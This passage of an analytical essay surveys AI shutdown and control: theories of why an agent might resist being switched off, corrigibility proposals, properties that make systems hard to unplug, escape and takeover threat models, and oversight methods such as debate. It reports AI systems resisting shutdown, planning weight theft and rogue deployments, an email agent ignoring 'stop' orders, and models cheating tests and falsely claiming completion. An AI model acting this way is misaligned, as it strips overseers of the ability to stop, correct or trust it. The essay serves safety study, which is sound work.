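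Rehearsals can show whether a plan works. A company could stop a small part of its service on a quiet day and measure how long it takes to find the right person, carry out the order and confirm that every copy of the model has stopped. Customers can practise too. A hospital that has worked without its AI model for an afternoon will know which tasks it needs to do another way. If customers divide their work among suppliers, as Maldonado expects, a shutdown will disrupt them less. But the company that orders the shutdown may lose more business, because its customers can switch to a rival immediately.

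Gruetzemacher argues that preparing society for shutdowns makes leaders more willing to order them. Stockpiles of food and medicine, for example, would reduce the harm from turning off critical infrastructure. This is plausible, although greater willingness also makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely.

Restarting a system also requires a plan. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions before removing the threat recreates the original danger. Each day of a shutdown adds to the losses, so a company will face growing pressure to declare the problem solved. It could specify beforehand what evidence it needs to restart the system and have someone who isn't responsible for revenue make that decision.

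## Whether an AI system has reason to resist being switched off

The case for simple measures assumes that an AI system has no reason to resist being switched off, or that its resistance does not matter. Theorists have argued for nearly two decades about whether ordinary goals give a machine such a reason. They have also proposed several ways to design machines without that reason, but each has a serious gap.

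### The argument from almost any goal

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has no survival instinct, but it can't play chess when it is off, so its goal gives it a reason to stop people from turning it off. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro used the same robot to answer roboticists who tell nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill that person, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. Omohundro expected machines to act on such tendencies "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

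The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals. He therefore expected many intelligent agents to take them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls self-preservation perhaps the most obvious of these steps, and repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

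Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. The agent gets an expected value of 7 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch. That gain of 3 gives it a reason to disable the switch.

But the agent may also have reasons to leave the switch alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, if the agent counts disobeying its operators as a loss of 15, it will leave the switch alone. But if the task is worth 100, the same 30 percent chance of shutdown means an expected loss of 30, which outweighs the loss of 15.

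### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that survival would be useful to a machine from the claim that the machine will rationally pursue it, which Bostrom's thesis conflates. For example, being a billionaire would be useful to Gallow, who doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent machine whose desires are unknown, and assigns a random value to every possible outcome. Every outcome has the same expected value, and learning the value of one doesn't help predict the others. Under these assumptions, the machine is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, because for every set of desires that favours staying on, an equally likely mirror-image set favours shutdown by the same margin. So Gallow gives no better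 than even odds that the machine will make choices that promote its survival.

Gallow does find three weaker tendencies. A machine with random desires leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards options that give it more choices later.

The preference for later choices comes closest to self-preservation. Suppose a machine can shut down now or stay on and choose one of nine projects. If it ranks the ten outcomes at random, shutdown comes first only one time in ten. Gallow uses Russian roulette to argue against concluding that such a machine favours survival. The machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a 1 in 6 chance of not surviving. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, only one of the eleven possible plans takes the safe option at the start, so a preference for later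 choices favours playing. The example shows that having more choices differs from surviving. But an ordinary off switch looks more like the project example, because a machine that is off makes no choices.

The tendency to keep current desires also matters for shutdown, since developers may switch a system off to retrain it. Gallow accepts that a machine with this tendency may be unlikely to let them. Southan, Ward and Semler doubt even this, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

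The weakest part of Gallow's argument is the assumption that desires are random, and Gallow named it as the place to object in an online discussion of a draft. Developers train AI systems to complete tasks, and most tasks take time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that if a goal requires the agent to keep running for a while, an earlier shutdown by definition makes the agent achieve less of it, even if the agent has no general tendency towards survival. This is a good reply for an agent halfway through writing a program, but it shows only that the agent has something to lose, like the 3 points in the calculation above.

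Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar also treated goals as random, but reached a more alarming result. They assumed that a trained system is equally likely to have any goal that fits its behaviour in training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of those goals favour continuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this assumption makes training irrelevant to anything the system hasn't seen before. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either. The objection is convincing, but it also weakens Gallow's reassurance. If training shapes a system's goals, people need to know what the training has taught it about shutdown, and they can't learn that from either calculation.

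Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would badly set back most goals, so an agent that resists shutdown to finish a list of sums might still comply if resisting would cause one. The dispute over simple measures also covers much smaller dangers. The agent in the Brown University example breaks into hospital systems without threatening humanity's survival, and its goal of collecting payments would suffer only if people stopped it. Thorstad reports that models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in some experiments, though clearer instructions usually reduced this behaviour and sometimes eliminated it.

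### The off-switch game

A machine might instead have a reason to leave its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it would, using a simple model with one robot and one human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
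- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off.

Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a strong reason to keep its switch working.

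Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gets +10 only if the action is good and the human allows it, and −20 only if the action is bad and the human allows it. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching itself off as long as *e* is below about 0.43, so even a fairly poor overseer is worth consulting.

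The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the fewer mistakes the human can make before the robot stops waiting for approval. If the action has a 95 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 percent chance of being worth −20, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. The robot waits only if *e* is below about 0.095. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

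| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Waiting is best if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | −2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 80 percent | 4 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 95 percent | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 99 percent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 10 | Never; a faultless human only ties |

So the robot has reason to accept shutdown because it is uncertain and the human has good judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information, which can't hurt a rational decision-maker. If the human pressed the switch at random, the decision would carry no information and waiting would never be the best choice.

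A confident robot has more reason to bypass the off switch when the human tends to stop good actions than when the human tends to miss bad ones. In the 95 percent case, if the human never stops a good action, waiting is better than acting even if the human misses most of the bad ones. But if the human catches every bad action and also stops more than about 10.5 percent of the good ones, the robot does better by acting at once.

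The paper models human error more realistically, by making mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. Its example of a poor overseer is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

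Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful if it is more uncertain about what the human wants than the evidence justifies, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The result also assumes that designers have already given the robot the goal of doing what is best for the human. It shows that a machine could have a good reason to leave its off switch working, but it doesn't show that developers know how to build such a machine.

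### Fully updated deference

The robot in the game can learn what the human wants only by waiting to see whether the human presses the switch. A real machine could also read people's messages, study their past choices or run experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine might disable the switch, gather this information and decide for itself. This is the basis of an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer to them.

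Suppose the robot in the earlier example, which is 60 percent sure its action is good, answers to a human who errs 10 percent of the time. Waiting is worth 4.6, so the robot waits. Now suppose it can first investigate by itself, with a 5 percent chance of reaching the wrong answer. If the investigation favours the action, the robot becomes about 97 percent sure that the action is good. It will then wait only for a human who errs less than about 6.6 percent of the time, so it acts without waiting for this one. A robot that foresees this has a reason to disable the switch before it starts investigating.

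This is harmless if the robot's conclusions about what people want really are more reliable than the human's, but dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong. If its designers gave it a mistaken idea of how human behaviour reveals human wishes, more evidence could make it surer of the wrong answer, and it would treat an attempt to switch it off as another human mistake. People most need the switch to work in this case, but the robot is no longer uncertain enough to let them use it.

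### Trying to remove the reason to resist

Researchers have also looked for designs in which a machine accepts shutdown however confident it is. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. As Thorstad summarises their conditions, a corrigible machine tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

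Soares and colleagues studied a method that changes a machine's goal to make the machine indifferent to shutdown. For example, if a machine expects 10 points from continuing and 0 from shutdown, its designers could give it 10 points whenever someone presses the shutdown button. The amount must be exact. With 9 points, the machine still has a small reason to prevent the press, and with 11 it has a reason to get itself switched off.

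The main weakness of making a machine indifferent to being switched off is that it then has no reason to maintain its switch. If a wire comes loose and repairing it would take a minute, the machine does better by spending that minute on its task. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach can at best produce a machine that is indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. That falls short of what Soares and colleagues wanted, which was a machine that tends to repair safety measures.

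Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked on a different problem in 2016. A machine that learns from experience may learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each trip by the stairs and 8 for each trip by the ramp, but staff stop half of its stair trips, and a stopped trip earns nothing. The stairs then average 5 points, so the robot learns to use the ramp. That is harmless, but the robot could just as well learn to use the stairs when no staff are around.

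Orseau and Armstrong showed that interruptions need not change the behaviour a machine eventually learns, if it uses an off-policy learning method and people limit how often they interrupt it. Off-policy methods estimate the value of the best course of action rather than of what the machine actually did. The main weakness is that this protects only the learning process, so a machine that already understands what the switch does can still work out that pressing it would end its task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the result as complementary to their own, which concerns what a machine chooses after it has learned.

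### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that the difficulty extends to a very wide range of agents. In his model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press less or more likely. Suppose the agent values the future at 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. If the chance of a press is 50 percent, leaving the button alone is worth 7. Reducing the chance to 10 percent is worth 9.4, and raising it to 90 percent is worth 4.6. The agent therefore tries to prevent the press. If it preferred shutdown, it would try to cause the press instead. Only an agent with no preference between the two outcomes would have no reason to interfere.

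The theorem requires six assumptions. Five are familiar from decision theory, and one of these is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button. In the example, preventing the press is worth 2.4 to the agent. If the agent cared enough about its later work to value the future in which the button isn't pressed at 100, preventing the press would be worth 38.4.

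Thorstad questions how much this theorem proves about real emergencies, because nobody in the model asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog will eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that would rather continue may prefer to stop once a person asks. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, much as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it ignores them. This is a fair criticism of the assumption about tampering, but it depends on the agent respecting human wishes, and people may need to switch a system off precisely because its training failed to produce that respect.

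Thornley's own solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences, which means it has no preference between some pairs of outcomes and still has none when one of them is slightly improved. By contrast, an agent that is indifferent between a short run worth 10 and a long run worth 10 will prefer the long run as soon as it is worth 11. Under Thornley's proposal, the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would have no preference between a short run worth 10 and a long run worth 11, or even 1,000, so it would have no reason to delay its shutdown. It would remain useful because it would still prefer a better short run to a worse one.

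In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents this way in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares collecting coins. Some squares hold a button that makes the game last longer. The researchers scored each agent on how evenly it chose between the available game lengths and how many of the possible coins it collected in the time it had. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both.

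The main weakness is the loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100. An agent with incomplete preferences extends it half the time and averages 50.5. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because it does as well as possible in each length of game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. Thorstad considers the loss large and doubts that people should accept it without better evidence that agents will resist shutdown.

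How much the drawback matters depends on how often an agent can influence the length of its run. A chatbot that answers one question at a time may rarely have the chance. But if a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a delivery robot might recharge only half the times it needs to, so few customers would want it.

### A machine whose goal is shutdown

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, presented to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in 2026, Conitzer proposes giving an AI system a reason to seek shutdown instead of resisting it. Developers would make shutting down its primary goal and doing useful work its secondary goal. They would put the shutdown button behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could get through. A weaker system's best option would be to do the work, while a dangerously capable one would reach the button and turn itself off,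 as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to notice the danger or order the shutdown. Conitzer points out that when a design only lets people switch a system off, they must judge well and then act, even though they may prefer to keep benefiting from the system.

Conitzer sketches a proof that the valve would prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, based on four assumptions:

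- Any system close to a dangerous capability can already get through the barrier.
- Developers test such a system before they build a dangerous one.
- The system then presses the button immediately.
- The developers respond by not building anything stronger.

The valve's main weakness is that developers have to foresee every dangerous capability when they design the barrier. If they overlook one, a system could become dangerous while the button was still out of its reach. The other assumptions are also demanding, since a sudden jump in ability would give no warning, and the people who lost a profitable system might raise the barrier and restart it. Conitzer discusses these problems and recommends the valve only as an addition to other safety measures.

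A system that pursues shutdown might not do so in the way its developers intended. Conitzer worries that it could first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a system rewarded in training for steps towards shutdown may come to value the steps themselves and stay on indefinitely to keep collecting the rewards.

### Whether a physical switch makes this unnecessary

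A defender of simple measures might reply that none of this theory matters if a person can pull out a cable, which works whatever the machine prefers and doesn't require anyone to give it precise goals. The theories assume that developers can set such goals, which they can't yet do reliably. As Conitzer notes, a language model's instructions are only one of the things that shape its output.

The reply is right about an agent that can affect neither the switch nor the person who holds it, such as the spreadsheet agent on an isolated machine with a separate timer. For such an agent, isolation is a better use of effort than research into incomplete preferences.

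A more connected agent might still mislead the person who holds the switch. In the off-switch game, "acting at once" includes this, because it means any way of preventing the human from switching the robot off. Such an agent's preferences therefore matter even if someone can unplug it.

An agent's preferences also affect how much protection people need. If it has no reason to resist, its switch will fail mostly by accident, and engineers can estimate how often from tests and maintenance records. Those records are a poor guide if the agent does have a reason, because it may try to make the switch fail. Making an agent corrigible doesn't remove the need for a switch, because an agent that is willing to stop still needs a reliable way to receive the order.

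A preference is harder to check than a switch, which one person can test by pressing it. The agent that counts disobedience as a loss of 15 would pass every shutdown test on tasks worth 10, even if it knew shutdown was certain. But it would disable the switch on a task worth 100, even with only a 30 percent chance of shutdown.

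## How a capable agent could overlook or defeat a simple measure

A capable agent may have a reason to resist shutdown but be unable to. For example, it might not foresee a simple measure, in which case the measure works. It might instead act to make the measure useless. Even an agent with no reason to resist might fail to stop because it loses or ignores the order.

### The planner and the cable

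A machine that plans better than any person could still overlook something simple. Its thousand-step plan might allow for everything its operators could do, yet fail at step twelve because a cleaner who knows nothing about the plan unplugs the machine to use a vacuum cleaner.

The story appeals to defenders of simple measures because the cleaner doesn't have to outthink the machine. Kraus (2025) makes the general point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that intelligence is not the same as power. But the story leaves out whether the machine knew about the cable. If it knew and could do nothing, unplugging it will work again. If it hadn't thought of the cable, people were lucky, and a later system that learns of the episode may not make the same mistake.

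One reply is that a system trained on human writing certainly knows that computers can be unplugged. Its training text probably includes electrical manuals, reports of power failures and decades of fiction about people unplugging computers. If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asks whether people could exploit an AI's critical weakness, and its short answer is "No". Its page *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that a superintelligent adversary would know its own vulnerabilities, and ours, better than we do.

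The reply is convincing about general knowledge but less so about particulars. A model that has read about circuit breakers may not know which breaker feeds its own servers or who has the key to the room. It also has to apply what it knows at the right moment, and it could fail to, just as people who know that phone batteries run out still forget to charge them.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents were weak at this kind of foresight in early 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary might do.

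That weakness may not last. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. It would be unwise to rely on an agent overlooking the cable. It is safer to judge any measure by whether it would still work if the agent knew all about it.

### Whether to keep the measure secret

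Cryptographers have applied that test since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder included the same idea, which they called open design, among their eight principles for protecting computers. A key is easier to hide and replace than a whole mechanism.

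Suppose a company installs a hidden breaker and tells 50 employees about it, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of mentioning it somewhere the agent can read, such as an email or a maintenance record. The chance that nobody mentions it that year is about 36 percent (0.98 to the 50th power). If only five people know, the chance rises to about 90 percent, but all five might be off duty when somebody needs the breaker. Secrecy also keeps outside experts from inspecting the breaker.

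A company can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep its passwords secret, as long as it assumes that the agent knows a power cutoff exists and how it works. The timing of inspections can also serve as a secret, like a password. An agent that learns an inspector comes at nine every morning knows when to behave well, but if the inspector rolls dice each day to choose the hour, the agent can't predict it even if it knows about the dice.

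Secrecy probably protects a physical cutoff somewhat better than it protects a cipher, because an attacker can practise on a copy of a cipher machine but may get only one attempt at a guarded breaker. A hidden breaker can therefore be a useful extra safeguard, as long as the other measures would be enough without it.

### The agent that kept deleting email

An agent can also keep going because an instruction has dropped out of the text it is working from. This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email, on a desktop computer at home. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting emails. In her account, quoted in Ahmed's Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering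 is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains how the instruction probably got lost. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the user's instructions and everything else the agent reads, including the emails. When it fills up, the software compresses the older text and loses some of the detail. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the agent kept the task of clearing out old email but lost the condition that it should wait.

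The agent also carried on when she objected. Screenshots quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* show her writing "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". She finally shut down the processes on the computer by hand. Yue never sent the word "stop" by itself. According to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, that message reportedly does make OpenClaw abort a task, though the user has to repeat it if several tasks are queued.

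The story depends on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. But the account is plausible, partly because it embarrassed Yue, who called it a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but that did not show it would work well on a larger one.

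Both sides of the dispute can cite this episode. Nothing in it suggests that the agent was protecting itself, and Yue stopped it with the crudest measure available, going to the machine and ending its processes. But this worked only because she was close enough to run there. If she had been on a plane, the agent could have finished what it was doing.

The instructions that failed don't meet the definition of a simple measure, because nobody can fully check how a model will weigh one sentence against thousands of emails. The built-in "stop" command comes closer, but it falls short of the red button on an industrial machine because the user has to send one exact word, and somebody watching their email disappear will type whatever comes to mind. A button in the phone app that ended every task without involving the model would have suited Yue better.

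She could also have withheld permission to delete. Other users suggested saving the instruction in a file that survives compression, or having a second OpenClaw agent monitor the first. The file would probably have prevented this lapse, though the model would still have had to follow the instruction. The second agent might have lost the instruction in the same way.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

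AI safety researchers use the word "un-unpluggability" for the properties that make a system hard to switch off. It covers speed, going unnoticed, redundancy, people's dependence on the system, the ability to defend itself, and replication. None of these requires a motive, because a system can acquire them through accidents or its developers' ordinary choices as well as through its own actions.

An off switch is useless if the damage is done before anyone can reach it. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), which summarises a TechRadar report, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in about 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,800 files. An automatic limit on deletions per minute could have stopped the agent much sooner, and it is simple enough for one person to understand.

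People can make up for slow reactions if they notice a danger early. But they may not notice what a system has become able to do, or they may know its abilities and miss the harm it is doing. Warning signs also don't help if nobody acts on them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), researchers say that warning signs appeared two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signs should have triggered a faster response.

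Software engineers build in redundancy so that no single failure, such as a broken machine, stops a service. This also means that someone who wants to stop the service has to find and stop every part that could keep it going. Suppose there are 100 copies of a model, and a shutdown has a 99 percent chance of working on each one independently. The chance of stopping all of them is only about 37 percent (0.99 to the 100th power). A surviving copy may be harmless, but if it can start others, people will have to begin the shutdown again.

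Unplugging the original machine does not stop copies of a system that are already running elsewhere, so the timing of a response is critical. Imagine a system whose copies double in number every day, starting from one, and a response team that can remove 1,000 copies a day. If the team starts on day nine, when there are 512 copies, it finishes within two days. If it starts on day eleven, when there are 2,048, the system adds copies faster than the team can remove them. Real growth would slow as the system ran out of suitable hardware. Each copy of a large model needs a lot of computing power, which is a reason to protect chips and watch for unexplained use of them.

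When people depend on an AI system, they may not want to pull the plug even though it still works. Governments keep banks that are "too big to fail" from failing because so many people would suffer. Hospitals that rely on an AI system have a similarly good reason to object to a shutdown, and so do people who regard a chatbot as a friend. This dependence can develop around a harmless system and remain when a more dangerous version replaces it. It also makes it harder to say who "we" refers to in "we can always unplug it", since some people would object.

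A system's ability to defend itself includes anything it could use to block or deter a shutdown. At the extreme, this could mean weapons or cyberattacks. But legal protection and public sympathy can also defend a system, and its owner may provide both. A company that challenges a shutdown order in court makes its model harder to shut down, whatever the model does.

Developers have commercial reasons to provide speed and redundancy and to encourage dependence on their systems. They have much less reason to want a system that hides its behaviour, copies itself without permission or defends itself against them. Those properties are more likely to come from mistakes, malicious users or the system's own actions. So a system that began to resist might already have the speed, redundancy and dependent users that would make it harder to stop.

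METR's Frontier Risk Report found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. However, METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

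### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that pulling the plug would fail against a superintelligence even if the plug worked perfectly. They point out that companies have already seen AI systems planning to steal their own weights, and explained each case away by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that it happened only because the test was contrived. If companies keep responding this way, only the AI's lack of ability will prevent an escape.

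Unplugging the machine that a superintelligence originally ran on might not stop it. It would hide its plans, so by the time its operators noticed an escape, it might be running in the data center of a country that refused to switch it off, or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

The companies' excuses may have been reasonable, since an incompetent attempt in an artificial test is weak evidence of danger in ordinary use. But incompetence is only a temporary reassurance, and a company that relies on it needs to know when the agent has become competent.

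Kraus replies that people can make each step of an escape harder. They could protect the weights better and use cheap, fast AI models to watch for signs of malice. A hostile system might also face opposition from billions of humans and many other AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people wouldn't know how to steer those other agents either, so the agents might side with one another. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent that.

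Suppose an escape requires five steps, and the system has an independent 80 percent chance of succeeding at each. It escapes about 33 percent of the time. If better precautions reduce each chance to 50 percent, it escapes about 3 percent of the time. Modest improvements can therefore be worthwhile, but this calculation is too optimistic for a very capable system. The same ability might help it at every step, and it could wait until conditions were favourable.

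A stronger objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why AI systems would go straight from being too weak to escape to being too strong to stop. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review published in Asterisk magazine in September 2025, argues that their certainty depends on a sudden jump in ability. Many safety researchers instead expect AI systems to improve over years, which would give people several chances to catch one misbehaving and take precautions. Yudkowsky denied that the argument needs a sudden jump, but Collier was not persuaded.

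In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident that present work will be insufficient, when control measures might give people time to do more. He still considers the risk of an AI takeover serious, and has put it at 1 to 10 percent.

These objections succeed against the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but they give less support to the view that being able to unplug a system is enough to control it. Gradual progress provides chances to catch a system only if someone watches for its failed attempts and takes them seriously, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies will do this.

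Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee that the failed attempts will be visible. An agent that can attempt an escape but can't judge whether it will succeed is likely to try too early and get caught, while an agent with better judgement would wait. METR's findings suggest that the agents of early 2026 were better at engineering than at stealth or strategy, the combination most likely to produce visible failures. If such failures become rarer, people will need a way to tell whether agents have become safer or only more careful.

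## What sophisticated oversight adds and where it fails

An off switch can stop an agent that is visibly deleting files, but it doesn't help when an agent hands over a proof, program or plan with a subtle mistake that nobody has noticed. The case for sophisticated oversight is that people need help finding such mistakes, and will need more help as AI systems take on work that no human expert can judge.

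In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters even if no AI system is hostile. Suppose a company uses AI agents to research whether its next model will be safe. Some of the work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs, but some takes judgement, such as deciding whether a good score on an honesty test means the model will be honest in untested situations. People often get such questions wrong, and developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may also be mistakes no person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test.

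There are early signs of the problem. When researchers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 percent of cases. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so their argument depends partly on a forecast that they will become harder to catch. The argument is also stronger for work where mistakes take longer to notice. If an agent writes a faulty payroll program, employees will notice when their pay is wrong, but a company that wrongly concludes its next model is safe may not find out until after releasing it.

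### Debate

In a debate, one AI model defends an answer and another attacks it in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The two models can reply to each other's points. Developers can reward whichever model wins, so that both get better at arguing. They hope that pointing out a mistake is easier than defending one.

Suppose the answer is a proof with 1,024 steps, too long for the judge to check. The critic claims that the mistake is in the second half, then in the third quarter, and so on. After ten rounds of halving, only one step is in dispute, and the judge can check it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate a judge must inspect, and concludes that even complex tasks may require very little human judgement.

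This works only if the critic can find the mistake. A dishonest debater might offer a long argument containing a mistake that neither the critic nor the judge can locate. Theorists call this the obfuscated argument problem, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports some progress on it through new rules for debate.

Debate seems to help human judges somewhat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't improve.

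An accuracy of 57.6 percent is still not much better than tossing a coin, although the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Groups of people who combined their answers by weighted voting reached 65.3 percent. The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, but that drop could be due to chance.

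Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could run the same check before relying on debate.

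Debate may be more useful for training models than for judging finished work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers used the known correct answers to reward the model, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the first and last of these.

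Avoiding the later decline matters more than the two-point gain in accuracy, which is small. Developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked if nobody knows the correct answers, so they may keep training the model as it gets worse. The method also needed careful tuning. The critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers until the researchers limited the length of its replies.

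### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

Another way to study oversight is to let a weak model teach a strong one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system more capable than they are. Researchers train the strong model only on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, then measure whether it does better than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the original 2023 finding that a GPT-4-level model trained on a GPT-2-level model's answers recovered a substantial part of the performance difference between them.

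Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, and the student would get 80 percent right if it learned from correct answers. If the student learns from the teacher instead and gets 75 percent right, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

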